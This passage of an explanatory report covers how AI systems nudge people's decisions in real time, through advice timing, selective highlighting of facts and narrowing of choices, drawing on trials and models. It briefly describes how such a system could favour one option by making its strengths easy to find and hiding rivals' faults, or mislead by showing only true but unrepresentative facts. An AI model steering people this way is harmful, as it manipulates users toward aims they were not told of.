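# Real-Time Nudging of Human Decisions by AI Systems and Its Ethical Limits

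## What is a real-time nudge?

A real-time nudge is a change in how a choice is presented to someone, made during a task in response to what the person is doing. Like any nudge, it makes one option more likely without removing the others or much changing what the person pays. Forms, shop shelves and web pages have long carried nudges. AI systems can now deliver them line by line while someone works, so it matters how strongly these nudges steer people and when doing so wrongs them.

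Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, uses real-time nudges in customer service on its Taobao shopping platform. Workers there answer customers by text, often several at once. During a chat, an AI assistant displays two lines of text that only the worker can see, one diagnosing the customer's problem and the other proposing a solution. For instance, it might identify a question about the status of an exchange and suggest offering to speed it up. The worker can send a suggestion with one click, copy and edit it first, or ignore it and type something else.

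*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week randomised trial of this assistant that Alibaba ran in January and February 2024. The 5,940 workers in the trial had been in the job for less than a year. Access to the assistant cut the time workers took to identify the customer's problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not measurably change.

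The workers were free to refuse the suggestions, and they used one in 21.5% of chats. Almost 18% of those with access never used one, while about 6% used one in every chat. Workers sent suggestions unedited about three times as often as they edited them first. The one-click button may have contributed to this, but the suggestions may also have been good enough to send as written. The trial did not vary the button, so its effect is unknown.

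### Nudges and choice architecture

The term "nudge" in this sense comes from *Nudge*, by the economist Thaler and the legal scholar Sunstein (2008), which defines it as "any aspect of the choice architecture that alters people's behavior in a predictable way" while leaving every option open and economic incentives largely unchanged. Choice architecture is the context in which people decide: the order of dishes on a counter, the wording of a form, the option a website has ticked in advance. People who organise that context are choice architects, often without realising it. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a school cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban removes an option.

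The book opens with a fictional cafeteria director, Carolyn, who changes the consumption of some foods by as much as 25% just by rearranging the cafeteria. The figure is an illustration rather than a finding, and the argument does not depend on it. Food has to go somewhere, so Carolyn cannot avoid influencing what children eat; she can only choose how. Schneider, Weinmann and vom Brocke (2018) likewise argue in *Digital Nudging* that no interface presents choices neutrally.

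The Alibaba assistant fits this definition. Workers can still type any reply they could have typed before, ignoring the box takes almost no effort, and nothing in the design that Ni and colleagues describe pays workers for using it. In *How do Decision Support Systems Nudge?*, Pedrazzoli, D'Asaro and Badino (2023) count a machine as nudging only if somebody programmed it specifically to influence its user, because every artefact influences behaviour somehow. Their worry that the term could cover everything is reasonable, but the effect on the worker is the same whether or not a designer intended it, and Thaler and Sunstein's broader definition has the advantage of including unintended cases.

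### What changes when software delivers the nudge

A nudge on a screen can be as simple as putting out a bowl of fruit. Schneider and colleagues describe an experiment with 96 people in which backers of a crowdfunding project could pledge $10 for an e-book or $20 for the e-book and a hardcover. About 31% chose the $20 pledge. When the page also listed the hardcover alone for $20, an option hardly anyone would want, 68% chose the $20 bundle. The extra option was a decoy that made the bundle look like a bargain. It was the same for everyone who saw that page and did not change in response to what they did.

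The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything, since a driver can take the hump fast and bear the jolt, or ignore a suggested turn. But the hump is the same for every vehicle, and slows even an ambulance on its way to a call, while Google Maps responds to a missed turn by working out new directions from the car's current position, using live traffic data. Yeung calls a nudge that updates continuously in this way a "hypernudge". The company also receives the data and can use them to adjust the guidance it gives everyone else, so a single design decision may reach millions of people at once.

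Software also allows some control over when a nudge appears. Schneider and colleagues point out that digital nudges act at the point and moment of decision, whereas a poster about healthy eating hangs in the corridor, away from the till. How much of that control the system has depends on its design. The Alibaba box shows its suggestions without waiting for the worker to ask. Tutor CoPilot, an AI system for people who teach mathematics by text chat, waits until the tutor presses a button, then offers three possible replies to the pupil. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 783 tutors in the spring of 2024. Pupils whose tutors had access were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a lesson, and the tutors asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. The tutor decides when to see suggestions, but the suggestions still influence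 the next message.

Nudges could also be tailored to each person. Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024), in *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, describe how this could work on a phone. The phone stores ready-made nudges and a record of its owner's habits, such as which sites they visit and how quickly they answer messages. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, tries out nudges at different times of day and keeps the ones that get a response. This is a position paper, and it does not test such a system. Alibaba's assistant fitted its text to the customer's problem, but did not try to learn which kinds of presentation a given worker found hard to resist. The distinction matters for the charge that personalised nudges are manipulative, because tailoring a nudge to someone's situation is different from tailoring it to their weaknesses.

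Personalising can also have an innocent purpose, because the same suggestions can help a novice and hinder an expert. In the Alibaba trial, the workers with the lowest customer ratings beforehand gained most from the assistant. Among the top-rated fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues found that when these top-rated workers used the assistant in a chat, they spent longer in their other chats before returning to that one, which would fit an interrupted routine.

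### Two meanings of the word

So far, the term "nudge" has excluded payment. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein (2018) counts reminders, warnings, defaults and GPS devices as nudges, but not subsidies, taxes or fines, because these attach a significant material incentive to the choice.

Some computer scientists use the word in a way that conflicts with that rule. In *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, Yu and Ho (2022) define an "action nudge" as an extra incentive for taking one particular action, offered at the moment of choice. One of their examples is a coupon that an online shop offers when a customer reaches a certain page. By Sunstein's test, a coupon big enough to matter is a subsidy, not a nudge. Yu and Ho also include reminders, such as a message that helps someone spend less time on social media, but they model any such intervention as a number of points added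 to one option.

The two senses are less distinct than Sunstein's examples suggest. Thaler and Sunstein concede in a footnote that hiding the candy raises the "cost" of choosing it, if effort counts as a cost, and that their interventions count as nudges only when such costs are low. On that view, a very small coupon differs little from a very small inconvenience.

The distinction between changing how a choice is presented and changing its price is still useful, because the two can have very different effects. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives two results from research on retirement saving, neither of which involves a nudge during a task. In the United States, automatically enrolling new employees in a pension plan they could leave raised participation from 49% to 86%. In Denmark, automatic contributions to retirement accounts increased saving far more than tax subsidies, which produced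 about one extra cent of saving for each dollar the government spent. The Danish comparison is better evidence that a default can have a larger effect than a financial incentive, because the American figure measures enrollment, not money saved.

In this report, "nudge" alone has Thaler and Sunstein's meaning, and "action nudge" means Yu and Ho's bonus.

### A model of a task with several steps

A nudge is hard to judge by the single choice it touches because it can also affect later steps. At Alibaba, the assistant makes its suggestions at the start of a chat, when the worker works out the problem and proposes a solution. Workers who used it also replied faster at the end, when the customer confirms that the matter is settled.

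Yu and Ho use the standard mathematical model of such tasks, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the situations a person can be in, called states, the actions they can take, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function, which specifies how much each action in each state is worth to the person. A policy specifies an action for every state the person might reach. Whoever runs the system can have their own reward function for the same task, and their goals may differ from the person's.

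People usually care less about a reward the further off it is. Discounting puts a number on this. Let d(t) be the weight a person gives to a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. The textbook assumption is d(t) = γ^t, where γ is a fixed number above 0 and no greater than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and as 8.1 if it is two steps away. The Q-value of an action is then the total reward the person expects from taking it now and following their plan afterwards:

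Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + d(1) × (expected reward one step later) + d(2) × (expected reward two steps later) + …

Here s is the current state, a the action, and R(s, a) its immediate reward. The person takes the action with the highest Q-value.

A small task shows what can go wrong. In state A, the person can rest or work. Resting gives a reward of 3 and ends the task. Working gives 0 and leads to state B, where finishing gives 10. Someone who gives later rewards full weight can reason backwards from the end. State B is worth 10, so working in state A is worth 0 + 10 = 10, which is more than the 3 from resting. With ordinary discounting, the person still works if 10γ > 3, so for any discount factor γ above 0.3.

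A short-sighted person counts rewards only a few steps ahead. Yu and Ho model this by setting d(t) to zero beyond some horizon, which may reflect a lack of time, information or capacity to think further. In the extreme case, the person counts only the next reward, so resting appears to be worth 3 and working 0. The person rests and gets 3 instead of the 10 available, a loss of 7. Looking one step further would have prevented this loss.

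Present bias is a separate problem, in which people's preferences change when a reward is immediate. Most people would take 11 dollars in 101 days over 10 dollars in 100 days, but many of them switch when the choice is between 10 dollars now and 11 dollars tomorrow. The extra dollar requires one more day of waiting in both cases. A fixed γ cannot produce the switch, because each extra day shrinks a reward by the same proportion whenever it comes. Yu and Ho instead use a hyperbolic discount, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means a steeper initial drop. With k = 0.2, 11 dollars tomorrow feels worth 9.17 dollars today, so a person would choose the 10 dollars now. When the rewards are 100 and 101 days away, the 10 dollars feels worth 0.48 dollars and the 11 dollars feels worth 0.52, so the same person would choose the 11 dollars.

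The same reversal can happen in the rest-or-work task. The table uses k = 3, which is very steep, to make it visible.

| Who is deciding, and when | "Rest" looks like | "Work" looks like | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every reward full weight, in state A | 3 | 10 | works |
| Counts only the next reward, in state A | 3 | 0 | rests |
| Present-biased, one step before state A | 0.75 | 1.43 | plans to work |
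| Present-biased, in state A | 3 | 2.5 | rests |

Calling the outcome a loss assumes that the 3 and the 10 capture everything the person cares about. Sunstein acknowledges the objection that outsiders often misjudge what people care about, since someone who fails to save for retirement may need the money now. Similarly, a worker who rests may be tired in a way the points don't measure.

Assuming these numbers hold, a nudge for the short-sighted person could simply be a message on the screen in state A that the reward for finishing is 10, which their reasoning left out. The present-biased person has already considered the 10 but discounts it to 2.5, so the same message would give them no new information. It may be better to nudge them one step earlier, when they still intend to work and might agree to have "work" selected in advance. An action nudge would add a bonus to "work" in state A,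 and a large enough bonus would get either person to choose it. But both people choose the same action without a nudge, so a system that has only their last action as data cannot determine which of them needs the reminder and which needs the earlier prompt.

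## How does an AI system steer a person by the advice it shows?

How strongly a recommendation influences a person depends partly on when they see it. Alibaba's assistant shows suggestions without being asked, while Tutor CoPilot shows them only on request. Even if the suggestions are the same, someone who reads one before forming an opinion has no view of their own to compare it with.

### Advice before, after or on request

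In *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues (2023) treat this timing as a nudge in its own right. They borrow psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast thinking, which is automatic and relies on rules of thumb, and slow thinking, which takes effort and attention. They add metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, such as judging how sure one is of an answer.

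Ganapini and colleagues expect people to think fast if the system shows its recommendation at once. The recommendation becomes an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little, so most will accept it. If the person decides before seeing the recommendation, any disagreement should make them think slowly about which answer is right. The system can also wait for the person's first decision, then disclose its confidence and past accuracy and ask whether they want its recommendation. Answering requires metacognition, because the person has to consider whether they need help.

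Immediate advice is quick and asks little of the person. The slower versions leave more of the decision to them and give them practice. Ganapini and colleagues therefore want designers to decide which values matter in a given setting, such as speed, learning or agency (the person's control over their own decisions), and to choose the timing accordingly. The ranking can change during a task, for example when time runs short. Their worked example aims at good decisions, learning and agency. It picks the timing from the system's confidence in its answer and from whether the system or the person has done better on similar tasks:

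| System's confidence | System has the better record | Person has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Person decides, then sees the recommendation | Person decides alone |
| Medium | Person sees the recommendation first | Person decides, then chooses whether to see the recommendation |
| High | System decides alone | Person decides, then sees the recommendation |

A system that decides alone is not nudging anyone, because the person no longer has a choice. The paper is inconsistent about whether the person keeps a say in the cases where the system is most likely to be right. When the system is highly confident and has the better record, one passage prescribes immediate advice, but the table lets the system decide alone.

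The framework assumes that people anchor on AI advice, which Ganapini and colleagues listed as an open question. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a partial answer from pathology. Experts who had already made their own assessment moved, on average, about halfway towards the AI's (a weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it). They gave the advice more weight under time pressure. The paper calls this moderate anchoring, but a sensible person would also give half the weight to a colleague they thought as good as themselves. Relying more on the advice under time pressure could be reasonable too, since a hurried expert has less reason to trust their own estimate. An experiment has to vary both the timing and whether the advice is right to tell anchoring from good judgement.

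In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) asked trainee teachers at a Chinese university to read classroom scenarios and choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group of 80 recorded an answer before seeing an AI recommendation, and another 80 saw the recommendation first. Half of the 12 recommendations were misleading. One misleading recommendation treated a pupil who rarely spoke in class as disengaged, although the pupil took notes and finished the work.

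When the recommendation was misleading, people who had judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer and were much less likely to copy the wrong recommendation in full. When the recommendation was good, their odds of a correct answer were about 18% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 40% lower to 13% higher, so it is unclear whether judging first makes people less accurate when the advice is good. Judging first looks very attractive when advice is wrong half the time, but if a real system's advice were wrong one time in twenty, even a small loss of accuracy on the good advice could outweigh the gain on the bad.

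Slowing people down does not always protect them either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three interventions meant to stop them accepting AI recommendations automatically failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

In an emergency, designers may not control whether a person sees the advice before or after deciding. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants had to decide quickly whether a patient needed treatment such as a blood transfusion, and the recommendation often arrived after they had made up their minds. Several said a conflicting recommendation prompted them to reflect, as Ganapini and colleagues would predict. When the recommendation was wrong, participants kept 29 answers that were already right and changed only two answers to wrong ones.

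Advice on request has a different weakness, because people often don't ask for it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 80 people judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI's answer was right 92.5% of the time. In half the trials the answer appeared with the photographs, and in the other half people could reveal it with a keypress, which they did 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People agreed with the advice more when they had asked for it, but they also missed correct advice they never looked at. This was a looser test of metacognition than Ganapini and colleagues propose, because nobody had to commit to an answer before asking.

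Asking the person first can also influence the AI. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians making diagnoses with AI, describes a system instructed to analyse each case before considering the clinician's answer. The transcripts suggest that the clinician's answer influenced the analysis anyway. If the system shifts its analysis towards the person's answer, it will produce fewer of the disagreements that are supposed to prompt slow thinking. A safer design would withhold that answer from the system until it had finished its own analysis.

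Patients seem to prefer that a doctor make an independent assessment before looking at an AI's output. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people were averse to doctors using AI for diagnosis, but not when the doctor followed this order.

### A model of how advice changes a judgement

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, model what advice does to the judgement itself. They assume that a person weighs up the features of a case and that advice changes the weights. In their task, people predict whether a patient has diabetes from six features: gender, age, history of heart disease, body mass index and two measures of blood sugar. Without advice, the model is

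H = sigmoid(w · x), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x lists the features, each scaled between 0 and 1, and w lists the weight that the person gives to each. The product w · x is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The person answers "diabetes" if H is above 0.5, which happens when this sum is positive.

When the system shows its recommendation immediately, the model becomes

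H = sigmoid((w + (2y − 1) × c × δ) · x).

The recommendation y is 1 for "diabetes" and 0 for "no diabetes", so (2y − 1) is either +1 or −1. The system's stated confidence c lies between 0.5 and 1. The last term, δ, describes how this person responds to the AI and contains one shift for each feature. All of a person's shifts have the same sign. If the shifts are positive, the person trusts the AI and reweighs the features in a way that moves their decision toward the recommendation. If the shifts are negative, the person distrusts the AI, and a recommendation of "diabetes" makes them less likely to say "diabetes".

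In an invented example, a person judges whether a patient has diabetes from two features. The patient's blood sugar is 0.6, and the person gives it a weight of 2. The patient has no history of heart disease, which is coded as 1, and the person finds this reassuring and gives it a weight of −1.5. The sum is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the person would say "no diabetes", but the AI recommends "diabetes".

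| Shifts (δ) | AI's confidence | Weight on blood sugar | Weight on no heart disease | H | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 2 | −1.5 | 0.43 | no diabetes |
| +0.4 and +0.2 | 90% | 2.36 | −1.32 | 0.52 | diabetes |
| +0.4 and +0.2 | 60% | 2.24 | −1.38 | 0.49 | no diabetes |
| −0.4 and −0.2 | 90% | 1.64 | −1.68 | 0.33 | no diabetes |

The trusting person now takes the blood sugar more seriously and finds the healthy heart less reassuring, although nothing about the patient has changed. The same person would resist a recommendation made with only 60% confidence. The rule doesn't depend on whether the recommendation is correct, so wrong advice, or advice from a system set to favour one option, would influence this person just as much.

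For advice that follows a first decision, Li and colleagues use the decision to narrow down which weights the person might have. They then apply one set of shifts if the AI agrees with the person and another if it disagrees. A third version covers systems that make no recommendation but can still change a person's answer by highlighting the features that matter most to the system's own answer. The model calculates H separately for the highlighted features and for the rest, then averages the two, weighted by how much attention the person gives to each. If the system highlights blood sugar in the example, H is 0.77 for blood sugar and 0.18 for the other features. A person who gives 70% of their attention to the highlight ends up at 0.59 and says "diabetes", while one who divides it equally ends up at 0.48 and does not.

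Li and colleagues tested the model on 202 online workers, who each judged 30 patients. Some worked alone, and the others had one of the three kinds of help from an AI that was right 87% of the time. The researchers fitted the shifts to half of each person's decisions and predicted the other half. With immediate advice, the model predicted 80.0% of decisions correctly, compared with 76.8% for the best standard method tested. With delayed advice, the figures were 82.5% and 81.2%. With explanations alone, the model predicted 71.5% correctly, slightly less than the 72.8% for ordinary logistic regression. The model's advantage was clearest when there was little data on each person, because it starts from how people in general decide and only has to learn how each person responds to the AI.

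Better predictions don't show that people reweigh the evidence. Someone who trusts the AI might keep the same weights and simply lean towards whatever it recommends, much as the pathologists' final assessments combined their first answer with the AI's. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these accounts, but they imply different effects for a patient with low values on every feature. In the model by Li and colleagues, advice about such a patient has almost no effect, because the shifts in weights are multiplied by feature values close to zero. If people simply lean towards the AI's recommendation, the advice would affect them as much as it does for any other patient.

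Li and colleagues also found that immediate advice influenced people who scored highest on a short test of reflective thinking more than it influenced intuitive people, which fits badly with the idea that such advice works through fast thinking. They suggest that the reflective people may have noticed how good the AI was. Explanations had a larger effect on intuitive people than on moderately reflective ones. Only about 50 participants received each kind of help, so the groups being compared were small. Still, the results are a reason not to treat acceptance of early advice as a sign that someone has stopped thinking.

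The model covers only yes-or-no answers. When there are many options, the system can also suggest several to consider or warn against some. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares these forms of advice and finds that warnings moved people less than the others. Still, when the AI wrongly warned against good treatment plans, the share of participants who chose them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

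### Learning which help to give

A recommendation helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong, so a system might do better by choosing what to show for each decision. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a man who wanted to become more flexible and could do pilates or go running.

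The researchers modelled this as an MDP in which the system takes the actions and the person is part of the state. It could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The state had five parts:

- whether the person was low or high in "need for cognition", meaning how much they like effortful thinking
- which of four concepts the question turned on, such as safety or the person's goal
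- whether the AI's answer to the question was right
- how well the person had done on that concept so far
- how well the person had done on three questions at the start

With four concepts and two values for everything else, there were 64 states. The reward was

r = (1 − λ)p + λd,

where p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they correctly answer a later test question on the same concept without help. Setting λ to 0 makes the system aim at accuracy now, and setting it to 1 makes it aim at learning. For accuracy the researchers also set the discount factor to 0, so the system ignored everything after the current question. They trained it on the records of 142 people who had received the different kinds of help more or less at random. From these records it estimated the Q-value of each kind of help in each state, and then chose the highest.

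The version optimized for accuracy mostly learned to show something when the AI was right and nothing when it was wrong. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, it did better than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. In the smaller experiment, people high in need for cognition got 75% of questions right with its help, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI. In the larger one, people low in need for cognition got 77% right, compared with 73% for the AI.

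These results depend heavily on the third part of the state, whether the AI's advice is correct, which a system in ordinary use does not know. Buçinca and colleagues say that giving the system this information is unrealistic. A news article from Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes the system as taking account of the AI's confidence, but in these experiments it used the correct answer. With only a confidence score, it would sometimes hold back good advice and show bad advice. The gains are therefore better read as a measure of how much withholding advice at the right times could help than as a forecast for a working product.

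Learning was much harder to improve. In the smaller experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more from the version designed to improve learning than from the one designed to improve accuracy, but no more than from a system that always showed recommendations. In the larger experiment, the learning version was no better than any of the alternatives. Buçinca and colleagues point out that the larger experiment had more test questions but fewer practice questions, which gave people less chance to learn.

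Another comparison in the larger experiment complicates the case for making people think. Explanations without a recommendation taught people low in need for cognition more than recommendations with explanations did, but also led them to accept more of the AI's mistakes. Someone can think carefully about an explanation and still be persuaded by it when it supports a wrong answer. People low in need for cognition also pressed the button only 21% of the time when the researchers collected their training data, compared with 52% for the others, so for many of them having the button was close to having no help.

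*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) explains mathematically why accuracy and learning conflict. In its model, an algorithm chooses which features of a case a person may consider, and the person has mistaken beliefs about how much each feature matters. Features the person already understands give the best answers now, while more informative features give worse answers until the person learns to use them. The more weight the algorithm gives to future results, the more it selects the informative features. The model assumes that people learn from repeated use, which was difficult to achieve in the 33 questions of the Harvard experiments.

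A system can also infer why someone is likely to make a mistake. The system in *More Than Irrational* (2025) estimates a person's cognitive limits as they work, then suggests an action, gives a memory hint or does nothing. Two people who make the same mistake could therefore receive different help. The system's reward includes a penalty for intervening, which favors doing nothing unless the help is worth the interruption.

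### Finding one tip worth giving

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, looked for a single sentence of advice that would improve performance on a whole task. They built a game in which the player runs a kitchen and tries to serve four burgers in as few steps as possible. Workers must chop the meat, cook the burger and plate it, in that order. The chef is fast at cooking and slow at plating, the server is the reverse, and the sous-chef is in between. Players often have to choose between giving a worker a job they are bad at and leaving them idle until one that suits them comes up.

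The algorithm searched for tips of the form "in this situation, take this action". It went through records of earlier games, replaced the player's action with the tip's action wherever the tip applied, and added up the Q-values:

score(tip) = average over past games of the sum of Q*(s, a′).

Here a′ is the tip's action where the tip applies and the player's own action elsewhere, and Q* assumes perfect play afterwards. A mistake therefore counts by how much it worsens the player's result, however often players make it. As a shortcut, the method assumes that players who follow the tip will meet roughly the same situations as before. The researchers used the records of the worst quarter of players, who had the most to gain.

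They compared this tip with two others. Experienced players picked one from a list by vote, and a simpler algorithm picked the other based on how often perfect players make each move, regardless of how much the move matters. In the main experiments, 1,317 people played three rounds with a full kitchen, and another 1,011 lost their chef after two rounds and played four more without one. The table gives the average number of steps in the last round.

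| Source of the tip | Full kitchen | Steps | No chef | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues' algorithm | "Chef should never plate" | 22.99 | "Server should cook twice" | 37.14 |
| Experienced players | "Strategically leave some workers idle" | 24.06 | "Server should cook once" | 37.62 |
| Simpler algorithm | "Chef should chop once" | 24.04 | "Sous-chef should plate twice" | 38.37 |
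| No tip | – | 23.86 | – | 37.82 |
| Perfect play | – | 20 | – | 34 |

(The paper's main text gives 22.5 instead of 22.99 for the first result.) In both kitchens, the algorithm's tip closed about a fifth of the gap between playing without a tip and playing perfectly. The average gain was modest, but the effect on some people was large. Without the chef, 19% of those who saw the tip played the last round perfectly, compared with less than 1% in every other group.

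The players' own tips were either too vague to use or too cautious. After the chef left, experienced players realised that the server would have to cook, but not that the server should cook twice. People still followed their tip more often than the AI's, although nobody knew where the tips came from. This was partly because the players' tip required little change in behaviour, since people who saw no tip did what it recommended about as often as people who saw it.

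The algorithm's tip looked like a mistake because the server takes 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef takes eight. Many players ignored it at first, but the share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds. Those who saw it also picked up parts of the best strategy that no tip had mentioned, such as having the server chop once, so the tip seems to have taught them something about the game. The simpler algorithm's tip was also part of the best strategy, but players without a chef did worse with it than with no tip. It concerned plating, which comes at the end, when most of the time has gone on cooking.

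This kind of tip stays on the screen for the whole round and is the same for everyone, so it is less responsive than the real-time nudges described earlier. It also lets the player make any move. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger form of help in a wildfire game, where the system limits the moves a player can make.

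Bastani and colleagues chose a game for which they could calculate perfect play, but this is possible for few jobs. Where the best strategy is unknown, they suggest drawing the tips from the records of the most successful workers. People who followed the tips would then copy what those workers already do, including any habits that have nothing to do with their success.

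## How does an AI system steer a person by rearranging the task?

People can ignore advice, as many players in Bastani and colleagues' kitchen game did with the tip at first. A system can also steer people without advising them, by making some facts easier to look up than others or by removing some moves from the screen. If it works alongside a person, it can also choose moves that lead the person to change theirs.

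### Making some facts easier to look up

Learning about options takes effort, so people usually choose before they know everything about them. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, assume that people keep looking things up for as long as the likely improvement in their choice is worth the effort. If a system makes one fact easier to look up, a person becomes more likely to learn it and may choose differently as a result.

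To work out which facts to make easier, Callaway and colleagues model the thinking itself as an MDP. The state is what the person currently believes about the options. Each action is a piece of thinking, such as checking a price, and has a cost. One action ends the thinking, after which the person takes the option that looks best and gets whatever it is really worth. The system can lower the costs of thinking, within a fixed budget, but cannot raise them. It picks the reductions that maximise

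E[true value of the option chosen − total cost of the thinking],

where E stands for the expected value. Working out the best possible order in which to check things would take too much computation. The model therefore assumes that the person looks one step ahead, comparing the value of choosing now with the value of checking one more fact and then choosing.

In an invented example, a person can keep their current electricity supplier, worth 6 points to them, or switch to supplier X or Y. Each new supplier is equally likely to be worth 10 points or 0, and checking either one takes effort worth 3 points. Checking one supplier gives an even chance of gaining 4 points, an expected gain of 2, so it isn't worth the effort. The system has data showing that X is worth 0 and Y is worth 10, and it can reduce the effort of checking by 2 points in total.

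| Where the system cuts the effort | What the person does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | keeps the present supplier | 6 |
| Y, from 3 to 1 | checks Y, finds 10 and switches | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| X, from 3 to 1 | checks X, finds 0 and stays | 6 − 1 = 5 |

An AI system that reduces the effort needed to learn something useless leaves the person worse off than if it had not helped, because they spend a point on learning it.

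Callaway and colleagues tested the method on 150 people choosing between six gambles. A simulated lottery machine drew a ball in one of three colours, and each gamble paid a different amount for each colour. Some amounts were visible from the start, while others took up to four clicks to reveal, at one point per click. Revealing everything would have cost 36 points on average. The researchers took 6 points off this cost, either where their method recommended or in three places picked at random. People earned 89.66 points per problem with the recommended cuts and 81.55 with the random ones. Nearly all of the difference came from better choices, since people spent only half a point less on clicks.

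The method used the hidden amounts to decide where to cut. A system with that information could have named the best gamble instead, but the experiment did not compare the two approaches. Pointing to facts makes more sense when the person also has information that the system lacks. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) gives the example of a hiring manager, who can combine the highlighted parts of an application with their own knowledge and preferences.

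The same method can serve other goals. A system that maximises the chance of a person picking one particular option will make it easy to learn that option's strengths and its rivals' weaknesses. An online shop could do this by putting a phone's excellent camera on the front page and its poor battery life several clicks away. Callaway and colleagues consider it an advantage that the designer must write the goal down, because this makes the nudge more transparent and could let the person choose the goal. But the shop's customers would benefit from this only if the shop told them the goal.

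A later paper, *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023), applies the theory to familiar nudges such as defaults and finds that nudges built by the model improved decisions more than intuitive ones. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) describes the experiments and repeats them with AI models. Participants chose between baskets of prizes. They could see how many points each prize was worth, but had to pay to see how many of each prize a basket held. In the test of the model's nudges, six of these numbers were visible from the start. Three were always chosen at random. The other three were either chosen at random too, the most extreme numbers, or the ones the model had picked.

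Another experiment offered a default, the basket with the most prizes in total. Cherep and colleagues estimate that people earned 160.91 points without the default and 174.92 with it. Choosing at random earns 150 points, and perfect play earns 183.64. The default is best for someone who values all the prizes equally, so a person who cared about only one of them would gain less by accepting it and might lose.

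Cherep and colleagues tested eight AI models, the newest from around the start of 2025, and found that they were more sensitive to the nudges than people were, even after seeing examples of human play. A designer who tested nudges on such models instead of people would probably overestimate how much the nudges affect people.

### What people make of the selection

Callaway and colleagues assume that people take each fact at face value and don't wonder why it was easy to find. In their experiment, the number of clicks also varied at random, which made the deliberate cuts in clicks hard to notice. Outside the laboratory, people may well wonder why a fact is easy to find. *Nudges for Thinkers* objects to research on nudging that treats people as lazy, short of mental capacity and mostly unaware of their own reasons. It holds that people actively work out what to do, and someone doing so could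 read a prominent fact as a hint about what the designer wants.

Guo and Spiess compare the two kinds of reader. In their model, an algorithm sees everything about a case and shows the person a few features of it. A naive reader updates only on the values shown:

P(case | features shown).

A sophisticated reader also takes into account that the algorithm chose those features:

P(case | features shown, and the algorithm chose to show these).

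Suppose a summary of a job application doesn't mention the applicant's degree. A naive reader assumes a typical degree for someone with that experience, while a sophisticated reader considers why the algorithm left it out. A rule designed for sophisticated readers can convey extra information through its choice of features, but naive readers miss this information, and there is no limit to how badly the rule can serve them. Finding the best such rule is also NP-hard, so no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers, which usually means showing whatever is surprising about the case.

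A simulation tested this using records of about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same features for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 features other than the price. More information can be worse because a true fact can mislead. For example, a large garden suggests an expensive house, so it is better to leave the garden out when the house is unusually cheap for other reasons. No people took part, so the result depends on the model's assumptions about how readers fill in missing information.

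The simulation also assumes that the algorithm's designer and the person want the same thing. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with other aims could deceive people by showing only true facts and leaving out the most relevant ones. Checking the facts shown might not reveal the omission.

### Narrowing the options

Someone who has all the facts may still choose badly, and a system can prevent some bad choices by making them impossible. Straitouri and colleagues built such a system for their wildfire game. At each step, an AI trained to play the game scores every move the person could make. The system scales these scores to lie between 0 and 1 and allows the best move, plus every other move a for which

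score(a) + W ≥ score(best) − ε.

The parameter ε sets how much choice the person has, and W is a small random boost. Suppose five moves score 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.4 and 0. Ignoring the boost, the person can make only the move the AI scored highest if ε is 0, but can choose from two moves if ε is 0.1, three if it is 0.2, and all five if it is 1.

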